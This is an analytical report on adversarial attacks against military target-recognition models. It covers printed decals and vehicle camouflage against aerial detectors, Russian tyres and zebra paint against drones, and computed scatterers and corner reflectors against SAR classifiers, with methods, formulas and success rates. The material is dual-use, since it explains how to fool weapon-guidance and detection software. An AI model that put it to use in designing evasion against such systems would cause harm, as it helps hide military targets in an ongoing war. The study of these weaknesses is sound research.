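Shrestha and colleagues measured their own printer's colours instead of using the generic list that a non-printability score usually relies on. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than requested. They then limited the program to colours that this printer could produce. The decal also had to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle and closely resemble an ordinary cargo marking.

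The main test took place in a simulated city, with the camera 19 to 63 m up and anywhere from straight overhead to 70° from vertical. The decals, which were 2 m wide, were computed using seven vehicles and tested on three others, a box truck and two pickups, in 2,534 views.

The team attacked four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. They had white-box access to one model of each kind and relied on transfer for the other nine. They counted an attack as successful if the model located the vehicle without a decal but failed to locate it with one. They repeated every test with an ordinary decal of the same size.

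| Model | Success with computed decal | Success with ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 77% | 17% |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation, white-box) | 13% | 0.1% |
| RetinaNet (detector, white-box) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| FCOS (detector) | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The high figure for DeepLabv3 covers only the 27% of views in which that model located the vehicle to begin with. The detectors are closer to what this report means by target recognition. The computed pattern had almost no effect on them beyond that of any decal, even on RetinaNet, whose weights the team had.

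These results are not directly comparable with Woo and Lee's, which look much better for the attacker, because the two studies measure success differently. If a score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, Woo and Lee's measure records a reduction of a third, while Shrestha's counts the attack as a failure because the score is still above the threshold of 0.50. The studies also differ in their models, vehicles and limits on the design. Those limits can make an attack much less successful. In a matched comparison on SegFormer-B0 with a smaller decal, success fell from 4.2% for an unconstrained design to 0.1% for one that met all the constraints.

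Restricting the colours did not weaken every attack. Over three repeated runs, the printer's palette gave better results than an evenly spaced digital one on three segmentation models, and worse results on a text-prompted segmentation model and two detectors. The team suspected that duller or fewer colours make the program use simple shapes that still work at a distance, but rejected the idea after testing eleven more patches. The palette's hues mattered instead, for reasons the team does not know. Three palettes with the same number of colours and roughly the same lightness and saturation had success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%.

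The decal also seems to work differently from the toaster sticker, which dominated the picture by being conspicuous. Maps of which pixels support the label "vehicle" showed that support fell in the area under the decal, but the segmentation model's attention did not shift to the decal itself.

Success fell sharply with height. With the camera nearly overhead, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 69% at 19 to 30 m, 18% at 30 to 40 m, 7% at 40 to 50 m and 4% above 50 m. The simulated camera was coarser than the one in the worked example, and the decal was twice as wide. The decal was about 57 pixels across at 25 m and about 25 pixels at 56 m. The camera in the example would reach 25 pixels at 133 m, so these altitudes do not transfer directly to a better sensor. Success also fell as the view became more oblique, from 29% within 10° of overhead to zero beyond 60°.

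Against a munition that approaches from a distance, the pattern is weakest early on, when the software first picks out a target, and strongest in the last seconds, which is a disadvantage for the truck. It might still break the lock of a weapon that has to find the target again in every frame, but the experiment did not include a tracker or an approach flight.

Another test measured how much harder it is to make one decal work for all vehicles and views. The team computed a separate decal for each of 24 views. Even under the printing constraints, these decals defeated SegFormer-B0 in all 24 views, while a single decal for all vehicles and views did so in 10. The result for separate decals is an upper bound, because the program knew the exact camera position and did not simulate printing errors. Published pictures of a vehicle vanishing under a small patch may well have been made this way,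 so it helps to check whether the same patch was used in every picture.

Finally, the team printed the decal for two die-cast model vehicles. A small model photographed from proportionally close up fills as many pixels as a real vehicle seen from the air. The team took 24 pairs of pictures, with and without the decal, and 21 pairs matched the simulated range of heights. RetinaNet found the vehicle in both pictures of all 21 pairs. The decal worked only once, in one of the three closest pairs, at an equivalent height below the simulated range.

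No successes in 21 trials means that the true rate is probably below 13.3%, the 95% upper bound given by 1 − 0.05^(1/21). The team's simulated rate of 12.1% is below that bound, and at that rate 21 straight failures would still happen about 7% of the time. The bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pictures from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to seven and the bound closer to 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a proper test would need about a hundred usable pairs. They also say that the bound applies to scale models photographed indoors and on a driveway, not to full-size vehicles outdoors.

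### Camouflage over the whole vehicle

A roof decal is of little use against a drone that comes in low from the side. Camouflage over the whole body is visible from every direction, but the program then has to know how a flat design will look when it wraps around doors and a bonnet. It gets this from 3D rendering. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, describe a recent version that starts from photographs of the car:

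1. The program reconstructs the car as a cloud of small coloured blobs, adjusted until renderings of the cloud match the photographs.
2. It separates the colour of the surface from the light falling on it. Otherwise it might "paint" a highlight that exists from only one angle.
3. It renders the car from a chosen direction and distance in a chosen light, and another model adjusts the background to match.
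4. It changes the surface colours to lower the detector's confidence score.
5. It repeats this with other views, choosing the difficult ones more often.

The last step differs from the turtle method, which drew its viewing conditions without regard to difficulty. Lou and colleagues found that several existing camouflage methods failed from similar directions, probably because the car's shape and unpainted parts reveal it there. Their program keeps a running difficulty score for each set of conditions and draws the conditions with probability proportional to e^(score). With just two views, scored 3 and 1, it would pick the harder one 88% of the time. This shifts the aim from good average performance towards a tolerable worst case, which suits a vehicle whose crew cannot choose where the drone comes from.

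The camouflage was computed on YOLOv3 and tested on that model and seven others, in 4,320 simulated pictures taken from 5 to 20 m away. The table gives average precision.

| Detector | Plain car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 53% | 2% |
| YOLOX | 74% | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57% | 2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 63% | 6% |
| Deformable DETR | 59% | 2% |
| PVT | 73% | 25% |
| DINO | 90% | 74% |
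| GLIP | 94% | 67% |

The camouflage transferred almost completely to most of the conventional detectors. It transferred much less to DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues class as vision foundation models and which were also the best at finding the plain car. Nobody computed the camouflage against DINO or GLIP, so the result shows only that they resist an attack computed against other detectors, not that newer models solve the problem.

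For the physical test, the team put printed stickers on a 1:24 toy car and took about 1,200 pictures from 20 to 50 cm away. The average precision of YOLOv3 fell from 91% to 28%. Those distances correspond to 5 to 12 m at full size, so the pictures bore little resemblance to military aerial views, even though the camera looked down at 30° and 60°.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses real overhead photographs instead of a 3D model. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army's research laboratory and Florida State University, trained an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a photograph while keeping its shape, matching a chosen style and lowering the detector's confidence. The style comes either from the ground right next to the vehicle or from something common in that kind of scene,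 such as trees for a car park. The second option is for vehicles that move, since they can't be repainted at every stop.

Their aerial images show a district of New Zealand at 12.5 cm per pixel, which the camera in the worked example would reach at about 208 m. At that resolution, a car 4.5 m long is 36 pixels long. The attack still cut the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 98% to 18% with colours from the immediate surroundings, and to 28% with colours from the wider scene. Two existing patch methods, applied to the same images, left it at 89% and 97%. These results fit the arithmetic above, since a repainted car still gives the attacker hundreds of pixels at a resolution where a small patch has a few dozen.

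Camouflage computed on Faster R-CNN also transferred well to other models. Averaged over both styles, precision fell from 97% to 32% on YOLOv5 and from 95% to 19% on YOLOv8. When multimodal language models were asked whether the picture contained a vehicle, their accuracy fell from 96% to 11%.

There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. The generator makes a new design for each photograph, so the results resemble Shrestha's separate decals more than a single paint job that has to work all day as the view changes. A car coloured like the ground around it is also harder for any observer to find, so ordinary camouflage may account for part of the drop. The survey does not settle this, because the team asked people which method's colours best matched the reference area, not whether they could spot the car.

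Fang and colleagues tested the designs physically by projecting them onto 3D-printed models and photographing the models with a phone. They report a clear drop in detection confidence. However, a projector can produce colours and brightness that paint cannot. The team acknowledges that its method does not model the vehicle's 3D shape, its surface material or changes of viewpoint.

### The gap between edited images and photographs

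Lou's experiment shows roughly how much effectiveness an attack loses when it moves from simulation to a physical object. Against the same detector, the camouflage removed 96% of the average precision in simulation and 69% on the toy car. The comparison is only approximate because the scenes and distances differed, but the detector's weights were available in both cases, so lack of access to the model cannot explain the loss.

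Colour explains some of it. When Shrestha's program could use any digital colour, the typical colour in the finished patch was 8 units from the nearest printable one, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable. Light also matters. The detector's average precision on the toy car was 18% in normal light but 36% in low light, so the camouflage hid the car less well at dusk, when a crew might most want to move. The strips around Woo and Lee's cars probably failed because of their placement.

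Hartnett and Zhang, who co-wrote the RAND study, had printed patches for overhead detectors with other colleagues in 2022. They found the attack substantially harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested, and thought the real threat might be lower. Shrestha and colleagues think their own failed physical test supports this view, but say that none of these samples is large enough to measure the gap.

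All four of the 2026 physical tests attacked a detector whose weights the researchers already had. Only digital tests have shown that aerial attacks transfer to unknown models, and the tests on full-size cars did not go beyond 60 m. To hide a truck from an enemy drone at 500 m, an army would need a printed pattern that works at that distance against an unfamiliar model, and these experiments have not tested that combination.

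## Tyres on Russian bombers and striped paint on Russian trucks

Russia has several times changed the look of valuable equipment, apparently to confuse machine vision, according to observers. Ground crews laid old tyres on parked bombers in 2023, and army units painted bold black-and-white patterns on trucks in 2026. Unlike most experiments with printed patterns, both cases involve full-size equipment in a war. However, outsiders do not know which models the attacking weapons run or how often those models fail.

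### Tyres on parked aircraft

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS, a large propeller-driven bomber, at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. Earlier images were too coarse to show what the covering was, according to The War Zone, a military news site. An undated photograph in The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* later showed a smaller aircraft with tyres up to its cockpit glass.

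Business Insider recalled that some observers thought the tyres were shields, while others thought they would confuse weapons that find targets by matching images. The War Zone favoured the second explanation and suggested that the rubber might also break up the aircraft's infrared signature.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" during a discussion of AI at a Washington think tank. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* overstated her remarks by presenting them as confirmation of its theory. In the remarks the press quoted, Moore named no model or missile and gave no failure rate. She may have known of tests,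 but her remarks do not establish that the tyres worked against anything Ukraine fires.

Russia kept using the tyres. A month later, DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 on each wing of the bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base. The fate of individual aircraft is weak evidence of whether the tyres help. A bomber may survive because no missile came near it, and a tyre-covered bomber may be hit because a person picked it out, as operators did in Operation Spiderweb.

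### Stored pictures and learned detectors

Press accounts of the tyres tend to treat image matching and computer vision as one thing. A missile with an image-matching seeker carries a stored picture of the target or its surroundings. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a related use in navigation, where a drone compares its downward camera view with stored satellite images to work out its position. A seeker can lay its stored picture over the camera view at many positions, calculate how well the two agree at each, and steer for the best match. A standard measure of agreement is the normalised correlation:

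r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

- aᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the stored picture, and bᵢ its brightness in the camera view.
- ā and b̄ are the average brightness of each picture.
- r is 1 when both have the same pattern of light and dark, and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

Suppose the stored picture has 100 pixels, of which 40 show a pale aircraft (brightness 0.8) and 60 show darker concrete (0.4). An identical view gives r = 1. The same view in half the light also gives r = 1, because the formula removes differences in overall brightness and contrast. If tyres turn a quarter of the aircraft's pixels nearly black (0.1), r falls to 0.50, and if they cover half of the aircraft, it falls to 0.11. The seeker might then reject the match or find a better one elsewhere.

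Planners can counter this by loading a new satellite image of the bomber with the tyres on top, which returns r to 1 until the ground crew rearranges them. A stored picture of the whole parking area, with its taxiways and markings, would barely change when tyres appear, so the missile could still hit the parking spot.

A learned detector uses weights trained on thousands of images rather than a single reference picture, so it can find an aircraft that nobody has photographed beforehand. Tyres could affect it by replacing smooth wings and straight edges with rows of dark circles that no training image contained. Measuring that effect requires running the model, whereas in the correlation example it can be calculated from the tyres alone. The two approaches also overlap, since the drone in the IEEE Spectrum article uses a neural network to make its comparison.

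Striped paint on trucks is mainly a problem for learned detectors. Planners seldom have a picture of a particular moving truck at the place where a weapon will encounter it, so a weapon used against traffic needs software that recognises trucks in general.

### Black-and-white trucks on the supply roads

In the spring of 2026, Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian supply traffic well behind the front. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article based on reporting in *The Telegraph*, says these mid-range attacks quadrupled between February and May. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that reportedly costs about $6,000.

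The first widely shared pictures of a striped KAMAZ truck date from about 30 May. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* soon identified two designs on KAMAZ and Ural trucks, one with fairly straight zebra stripes and the other with leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels. Bluewin's *Zebra stripes against kamikaze drones* reported that painted vehicles then appeared increasingly often. In July *The Economist* reported, in an article that Infobae republished in Spanish, that some Russian drones now had similar patterns, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

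Russian military bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet's guidance, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana. Most commentators compared it to the dazzle camouflage that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, but the resemblance is not evidence that the paint works. Wilkinson's shapes were meant to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and speed, which they had to estimate to aim a torpedo. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express pointed out that recognition software does not rely on those measurements, according to Khomenko in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*.

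### Unfamiliar paint and computed patterns

The better argument for the paint is that it makes a truck an out-of-distribution input. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that painted vehicles no longer resemble the images in the classifier's training data. Dark green paint is probably one cue for a Russian truck, and the stripes cover much of it. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, expected the paint to affect any detector whose training data lacked such patterns.

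He also said that military models should stay narrow, so that one trained on military buses does not label school buses as military. This makes the paint more promising for Russia, because a smaller change in a vehicle's appearance can put it outside the range that a narrow model recognises.

None of these experts suggests that anyone computed the patterns against a recognition model. iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony* calls the paintwork fairly amateurish. To compute a pattern, Russian engineers would need the Hornet's model or a reasonable substitute. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym* says they have taken apart wrecked Hornets, but the findings it reports concern the airframe, navigation, cameras and radio link.

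Whether anyone computed the pattern makes no difference to the crew of a truck that the software misses, but it does affect how much anyone can expect from the paint beforehand. In the linear classifier described at the start, a computed change of 0.02 per pixel lowered the score by 2. Turning each mid-grey pixel fully black or white by coin toss typically shifts the score by only 0.5, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. An object that the model rated 73% likely to be a target might then be rated 62% or 82%.

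The effect on a drone could be far larger, because real detectors are not linear and broad stripes are not random pixels. Results from aerial experiments are mixed. A random roof pattern badly impaired Woo and Lee's detector, but an ordinary decal barely affected the detectors in Shrestha's study.

Striped paint may also transfer between models better than a computed patch, because it exploits a gap in the training data. Two models trained on similar footage of green trucks probably share that gap.

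### How much the Hornet does without an operator

Accounts of the Hornet's autonomy conflict. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which an operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, said strikes are "always authorized by a human". By that account, the Hornet is a semi-autonomous weapon.

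Nick Brown of the defence analysis firm Janes, however, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of the drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them (reported by Teslova, 2026, in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). He neither mentioned an operator's approval nor ruled it out. The Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin went further and claimed that software alone chooses and attacks the targets, in an interview reported for Russian state media by Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*. His claim is unverified and comes from one side in the war.

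The paint can help even when a human must approve an attack, because the software may be searching for targets before the operator decides anything. The War Zone thinks the Russians mainly want to avoid detection during this search. If a truck scores below the software's confidence threshold, the operator gets no alert and has to spot it unaided.

An operator's chance of spotting a truck that the software misses depends on how many drones the operator is watching. Suppose the software flags 90% of plain trucks and 30% of striped ones, and an operator with a single video feed spots 90% of the trucks it misses. Together they find 99% of the plain trucks and 93% of the striped ones, so the paint gains Russia little. If the operator watches five drones and spots only 18% of the missed trucks, they find 92% of the plain trucks and 43% of the striped ones. These numbers are invented, and they ignore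 that stripes are easier for a person to see, but they show why the paint could become more valuable as each operator takes on more drones.

The paint may help the drone in its final approach. According to Aktuálně.cz, the Hornet locks on from about half a kilometre away and attacks at 200 km/h, so it reaches the truck in about nine seconds. During that time, a simple tracker compares each new frame with a recent picture of the same truck that already includes the stripes. A Russian military channel quoted by iDNES.cz also doubted that black-and-white stripes would confuse a correlation tracker.

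High contrast should make a truck easier for such a tracker to follow. When two frames show the same scene with independent camera noise, their expected correlation is roughly the variance of the scene's brightness divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a dull truck whose brightness varies by the same amount gives a correlation of 0.50. A truck painted half black (0.1) and half white (0.9) has a standard deviation of 0.4 and gives 0.98. The paint could still break the lock if the drone also has to recognise the object as a truck in every frame, but it is unclear from public descriptions whether the Hornet does this.

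### Thermal cameras and human eyes

Defense Express expects little benefit from the paint because thermal cameras do not detect colour. Lrytas quotes the outlet as saying that the operator of a drone with a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, agreed that paint offers very little protection if the drone relies mainly on heat.

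That is roughly right, but black stripes absorb more sunlight than white ones and can become warmer, so a thermal camera might show a faint pattern on a sunny day. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, was more cautious, saying that the outcome depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines its two kinds of camera, and whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature.

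The paint makes the trucks easier for people to see. The War Zone concludes that it is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera. The Romanian article *Rusia scoate de la naftalină o tactică veche* reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said his troops would hit zebras, ostriches, rhinos or whatever else the Russians chose to paint. Russian commentators also mocked the stripes, and one channel wrote that they would help only if the trucks drove in the middle of a herd of zebras.

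The stripes could also help drones identify targets. The War Zone notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so developers could train a drone to look for the pattern, and anything carrying it would presumably be Russian. Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

### Retraining and repainting

Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. He said developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint and start the cycle again. RFE/RL suggests the swirling design may already be a second step.

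Which side gains depends on how fast each adapts. Suppose the Russian army repaints its trucks at a steady pace over 14 days, and Ukrainian developers field a new model 21 days after the first sighting. Suppose also that the paint works perfectly until then and not at all afterwards. Over those 21 days, the paint protects two thirds of the trucks on average. If the developers need only seven days, it protects a quarter on average during that week, and half the fleet is still unpainted when the paint stops working.

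Painting more trucks also makes the pattern stop working sooner, because it gives developers more varied images to train on. Developers do not have to wait for real footage, however. The War Zone points out that they can train algorithms in a digital environment, where they could presumably put many patterns on virtual trucks. It is unclear how well that would prepare a model for unanticipated designs. Moore had warned that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on such work and gain little once a new pattern arrived.

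Brave1 told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting", and told *The Economist* that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia. It gave no figures and has an interest in making these claims. Marijan argues that the paint may be worth using even if it doesn't work very well, because it is cheap and quick to apply, and in a war of attrition Russia may gain something by making Ukraine spend time on a response.

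### No published measurement

None of these assessments, the latest from July 2026, gives a measured effect for the tyres or the paint, or mentions even a simple test of a public detector on photographs of plain and striped trucks. Such a test would be easy to run, but it would show only how that detector behaves, and the Hornet's may behave differently.

Lrytas reports that the open-source group Tochnyi identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. This count does not show whether the striped paint protects trucks, because it does not separate painted trucks from plain ones and the first striped trucks became known only at the end of that month.

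Anyone making a more detailed count would have to compare it with the share of trucks on the road that carry stripes. If that share were 5% and the paint did nothing, about six or seven of 130 strikes should hit striped trucks. Finding only three would look like a halving of the risk, but chance alone would produce three or fewer about 11% of the time. The comparison would also have to allow for routes, since the army may first paint the trucks that drive the most dangerous roads.

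Strike videos are a biased sample because Ukraine can publish film of a striped truck that a drone hit, but has no strike to show when the software overlooks one. The videos also don't show whether the operator or the software found the truck. The drones' developers are best placed to measure the paint's effect because they can run the actual model on footage of painted trucks. Brave1's spokesman declined to comment on the specifics.

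## Reflectors and signals that mislead radar target recognition

Zebra paint has little effect on radar because it hardly changes how metal reflects waves several centimetres long. Radar also works at night and through cloud, so it may still detect a truck that a camera misses. Researchers have therefore asked whether metal reflectors or transmitted signals could mislead a radar classifier as printed patterns mislead a camera. They have computed many such attacks, but nobody seems to have published a test with a real vehicle and a real radar.

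### How the radar builds its picture

Most of this work concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. The time an echo takes to return gives the distance to the reflector. A pulse that sweeps a frequency band of width B can separate points c/(2B) apart along the line of sight, where c is the speed of light. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates a radar with a bandwidth of 591 MHz, which can separate points 25 cm apart.

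A single pulse cannot separate points that lie side by side. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, the beam from a one-metre antenna is about 150 m wide at a distance of 5 km, and the echoes from everything at the same distance within it return together. The aircraft separates these points by moving. If it flies 255 m past two points that are 30 cm apart, the point further along the track is 8 mm more distant than the other at the start of the pass and 8 mm closer at the end. The difference between the two round trips changes by about one wavelength, which is just enough for a computer to separate the points. At 50 m/s the pass takes five seconds and about 6,000 pulses, all of which contribute to every pixel.

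In the resulting picture, a tank appears as a handful of bright points with a dark shadow behind them, where the pulses did not reach the ground. Steel plates are smooth at this wavelength, so they act as mirrors and send most of the energy away from the radar. The bright points are strong echoes from places where surfaces meet at right angles, such as the join between a turret and a hull, and from edges and curved parts that face the aircraft. If the aircraft moves a few degrees around the tank, some points fade and others light up.

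### Ten vehicles from the 1990s

Nearly all the attacks use MSTAR, a set of SAR images that DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory produced in the 1990s. It covers eight types of armoured combat vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer, each imaged from all sides at steps of about one degree. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, trained eight networks on 2,747 of the images, taken from 17° above the horizontal. The networks then correctly labelled between 96% and 98% of the 2,425 test images, taken from 15°.

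These are convolutional networks. The first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local arrangement, such as two bright points side by side. Later layers combine those responses over larger areas, and the last layer gives ten scores, one for each vehicle. The network assigns the label with the highest score, even if the image shows no vehicle or one outside those ten.

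High accuracy on MSTAR is weaker evidence of battlefield performance than it seems. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all the images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene, so a network can learn to recognize the ground as well as the vehicle. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) say in *SRAW-Attack* that SAR recognition networks do tend to rely too much on the background.

### Pixels that no object can produce

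The earliest attacks on these networks applied methods developed for photographs, such as the fast gradient sign method. But a SAR image is first formed inside the enemy's processor, where an attacker cannot edit its pixels. An attacker can instead place a reflecting object or send a signal. Either one adds a spot of a particular shape to the image, surrounded by weaker side lobes that come from the way the radar focuses its data. A pixel pattern can therefore be used as an attack only if some set of objects or signals would produce it.

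Peng and colleagues showed how fragile some of the pixel patterns are even before anyone tries to build them. They applied a median filter, an ordinary way to clean up a noisy image, and measured how often the attacks still caused a wrong label, averaged over the eight networks:

| Attack | Unfiltered | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 46% | 10% |
| Carlini-Wagner, which seeks the smallest possible change | 99.8% | 1% |
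| Three simulated reflecting objects | 87% | 63% |

But robustness does not prove that a pattern is physically possible. Another pixel method, which works on the grainy noise of radar images, survived the filter better than the simulated objects, at 77%.

Training a network to resist pixel attacks also does little to prepare it for physical objects. When Peng and colleagues trained a network against one such attack, its accuracy against three simulated objects rose only from 8% to 11%. Training on simulated objects raised it to 46%.

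### Scatterers from a formula

The attack by Peng and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, searches for objects instead of pixels. It uses a standard model in which a vehicle's echo is the sum of the echoes from separate scatterers. For a single point, the model reduces to:

E(f, φ) = A · exp(−j · 4πf · (x cos φ + y sin φ) / c)

- E is the echo at frequency f when the radar looks from direction φ.
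- A is the strength of the scatterer.
- x and y give its position on the ground, and x cos φ + y sin φ is how far it lies along the line of sight.
- c is the speed of light.
- j is the imaginary unit. The exponential keeps track of where the returning wave is in its cycle, which is what the radar uses to place the point.

The full model adds terms for the scatterer's length, its orientation and how its echo changes with frequency and angle. Seven numbers then describe anything from a sphere to a metal corner. The search runs as follows:

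1. The program draws 100 random sets of scatterers and places them on the vehicle or in its shadow.
2. It computes what each set would look like in a SAR image and adds that to the recorded picture.
3. It calculates how each of the seven numbers affects the network's error and adjusts them, while keeping every scatterer no brighter than the vehicle's brightest point.
4. It repeats this up to 90 times and keeps the set that leaves the least confidence in the right label.

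The team tested the attack on 1,000 images that all eight networks had labelled correctly. The success rate is the share of those images that received any wrong label.

| Scatterers | Average | Most resistant network | Least resistant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 77% | 63% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% | 93% |

The program had the weights of the network it was attacking. When the team computed three scatterers on one network and tested them against the other networks, the average success rate dropped to 26%.

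The viewing angle is a bigger problem, because the program computes new scatterers for each image, and each image shows the vehicle from one direction. The 87% therefore applies to an attacker who knows where the aircraft will be and rearranges the objects for that pass. Peng and colleagues did not test whether scatterers computed for one direction still work from another.

They also add the scatterer's brightness to that of the recorded image, which only approximates what a radar would do. Real echoes that fall in the same pixel combine as waves, so if a reflector overlaps a bright part of the tank, moving it by a quarter of a wavelength, or 8 mm, can turn a stronger echo into a weaker one. The approximation matters little for a reflector standing alone on dark ground.

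### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

Some of the scatterers that the 2022 program finds could not work because they lie in the radar shadow. When the radar views the scene from 15° above the horizontal, a vehicle 2 m high casts a shadow about 7.5 m long, and a reflector 30 cm high would receive no signal in the first 6.3 m of it. The program still places scatterers there because a bright point in the shadow changes the outline that the network has learned.

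Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, therefore require every scatterer to sit on the vehicle. Their On-Target Scatter Attack uses the same scattering model but maximises a sum of two terms:

L + (λ/N) · Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

- L is the classifier's loss.
- N is the number of scatterers.
- S(xᵢ, yᵢ) is a score for the position of scatterer i. It has the same maximum value everywhere on the vehicle and falls away quickly outside it.
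- λ sets how strongly the program enforces the position.

While a scatterer is on the vehicle, S is constant, so the program only searches for changes that fool the classifier. If this search moves the scatterer off the edge, S drops, which causes the program to move it back. The program stops when all the scatterers are on the vehicle and the classifier's confidence in the right label is low, for instance below 10%.

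The team, from the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory, attacked nine classifiers with one, two and three scatterers. Eight were convolutional networks, and the ninth treats the image as a graph of connected pixels. The team used 100 MSTAR images, ten per vehicle, that all nine classifiers had labelled correctly. The success rate was again the share of images that the classifier mislabelled under attack. Ye and colleagues give the rates only in a bar chart and describe them as significantly higher than those of the 2022 method.

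That comparison favours the new method. Before scoring, the team deleted every scatterer that was not on the vehicle. The older program had no constraint keeping its scatterers there, so it lost some and had to fool the classifier with the rest. The result shows that the search has to include this constraint, but it does not show how much the constraint reduces an attacker's success.

The viewing directions were again fixed, and the vehicles did not move. The researchers chose the constraint partly with later work in mind, since objects attached to a tank move with it, while its shadow shifts as the aircraft moves. The scattering model also ignores height, which they intend to change. In a real SAR image, an object 2 m up on a turret appears about half a metre closer to the radar than the ground beneath it, so a point that looks correctly placed in the image may be in the wrong place on the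 tank.

### Corner reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

Lemeire and colleagues address the problem of viewing angle with trihedral corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates that meet at right angles like the corner of a box. A radar wave that enters the corner bounces off the plates and returns in the direction it came from. This works over a span of about 90° in azimuth (compass direction).

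The strength of a radar echo is usually given as the radar cross-section, σ. This is the size of an imaginary object that intercepts the wave, scatters it evenly in all directions, and so gives the same echo. For a reflector that sends back a flat wave from an effective area A, σ = 4πA²/λ², where λ is the wavelength. A corner with triangular plates and edges of length a has an effective area of a²/√3 when the radar looks straight into it. This gives the textbook formula:

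σ = 4πa⁴/(3λ²)

A reflector with 30 cm edges has a radar cross-section σ of about 35 m² at a wavelength of 3.1 cm, although its opening measures less than a tenth of a square metre. Because σ grows with the fourth power of the edge length, lengthening the edges to 36 cm doubles the echo. Using square plates instead of triangular ones with the same edge length makes the cross-section nine times as large.

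The attack uses four such reflectors. Their azimuths are 90° apart, so that one of them faces the radar whatever its direction. The program chooses their positions and tilt and the azimuth of the first:

1. It takes MSTAR images of one vehicle from all round, about 10° apart.
2. It calculates the signal that each reflector would return towards each of those viewpoints, including single, double and triple bounces off its plates.
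3. It processes that signal into a SAR image, as the radar would, and adds it to the recorded one.
4. It averages the classifier's loss over all the viewpoints and uses a genetic algorithm to look for an arrangement with a higher average. The algorithm keeps 40 candidate arrangements and repeatedly recombines and mutates them.

Averaging over viewpoints applies expectation over transformation, the method used for the turtle, to radar. The team mainly attacked AConvNet, a network designed for SAR images, and had its weights. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that received a wrong label after the attack, averaged over the ten vehicles.

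| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact angle | up to 99% |
| 1 | Angle to within 45° | 47% |
| 3 | Nothing | 41% |
| 4 | Nothing | 69% |
| 8 | Nothing | 82% |
| 4, placed at random but still facing four ways | Nothing | 7% |

In the first row, the program computed a reflector for one image and tested it on that same image. The earlier papers assumed this situation, which explains why their figures look so good. When the attacker doesn't know the angle, the success rate is about 30 percentage points lower, even with four reflectors instead of one.

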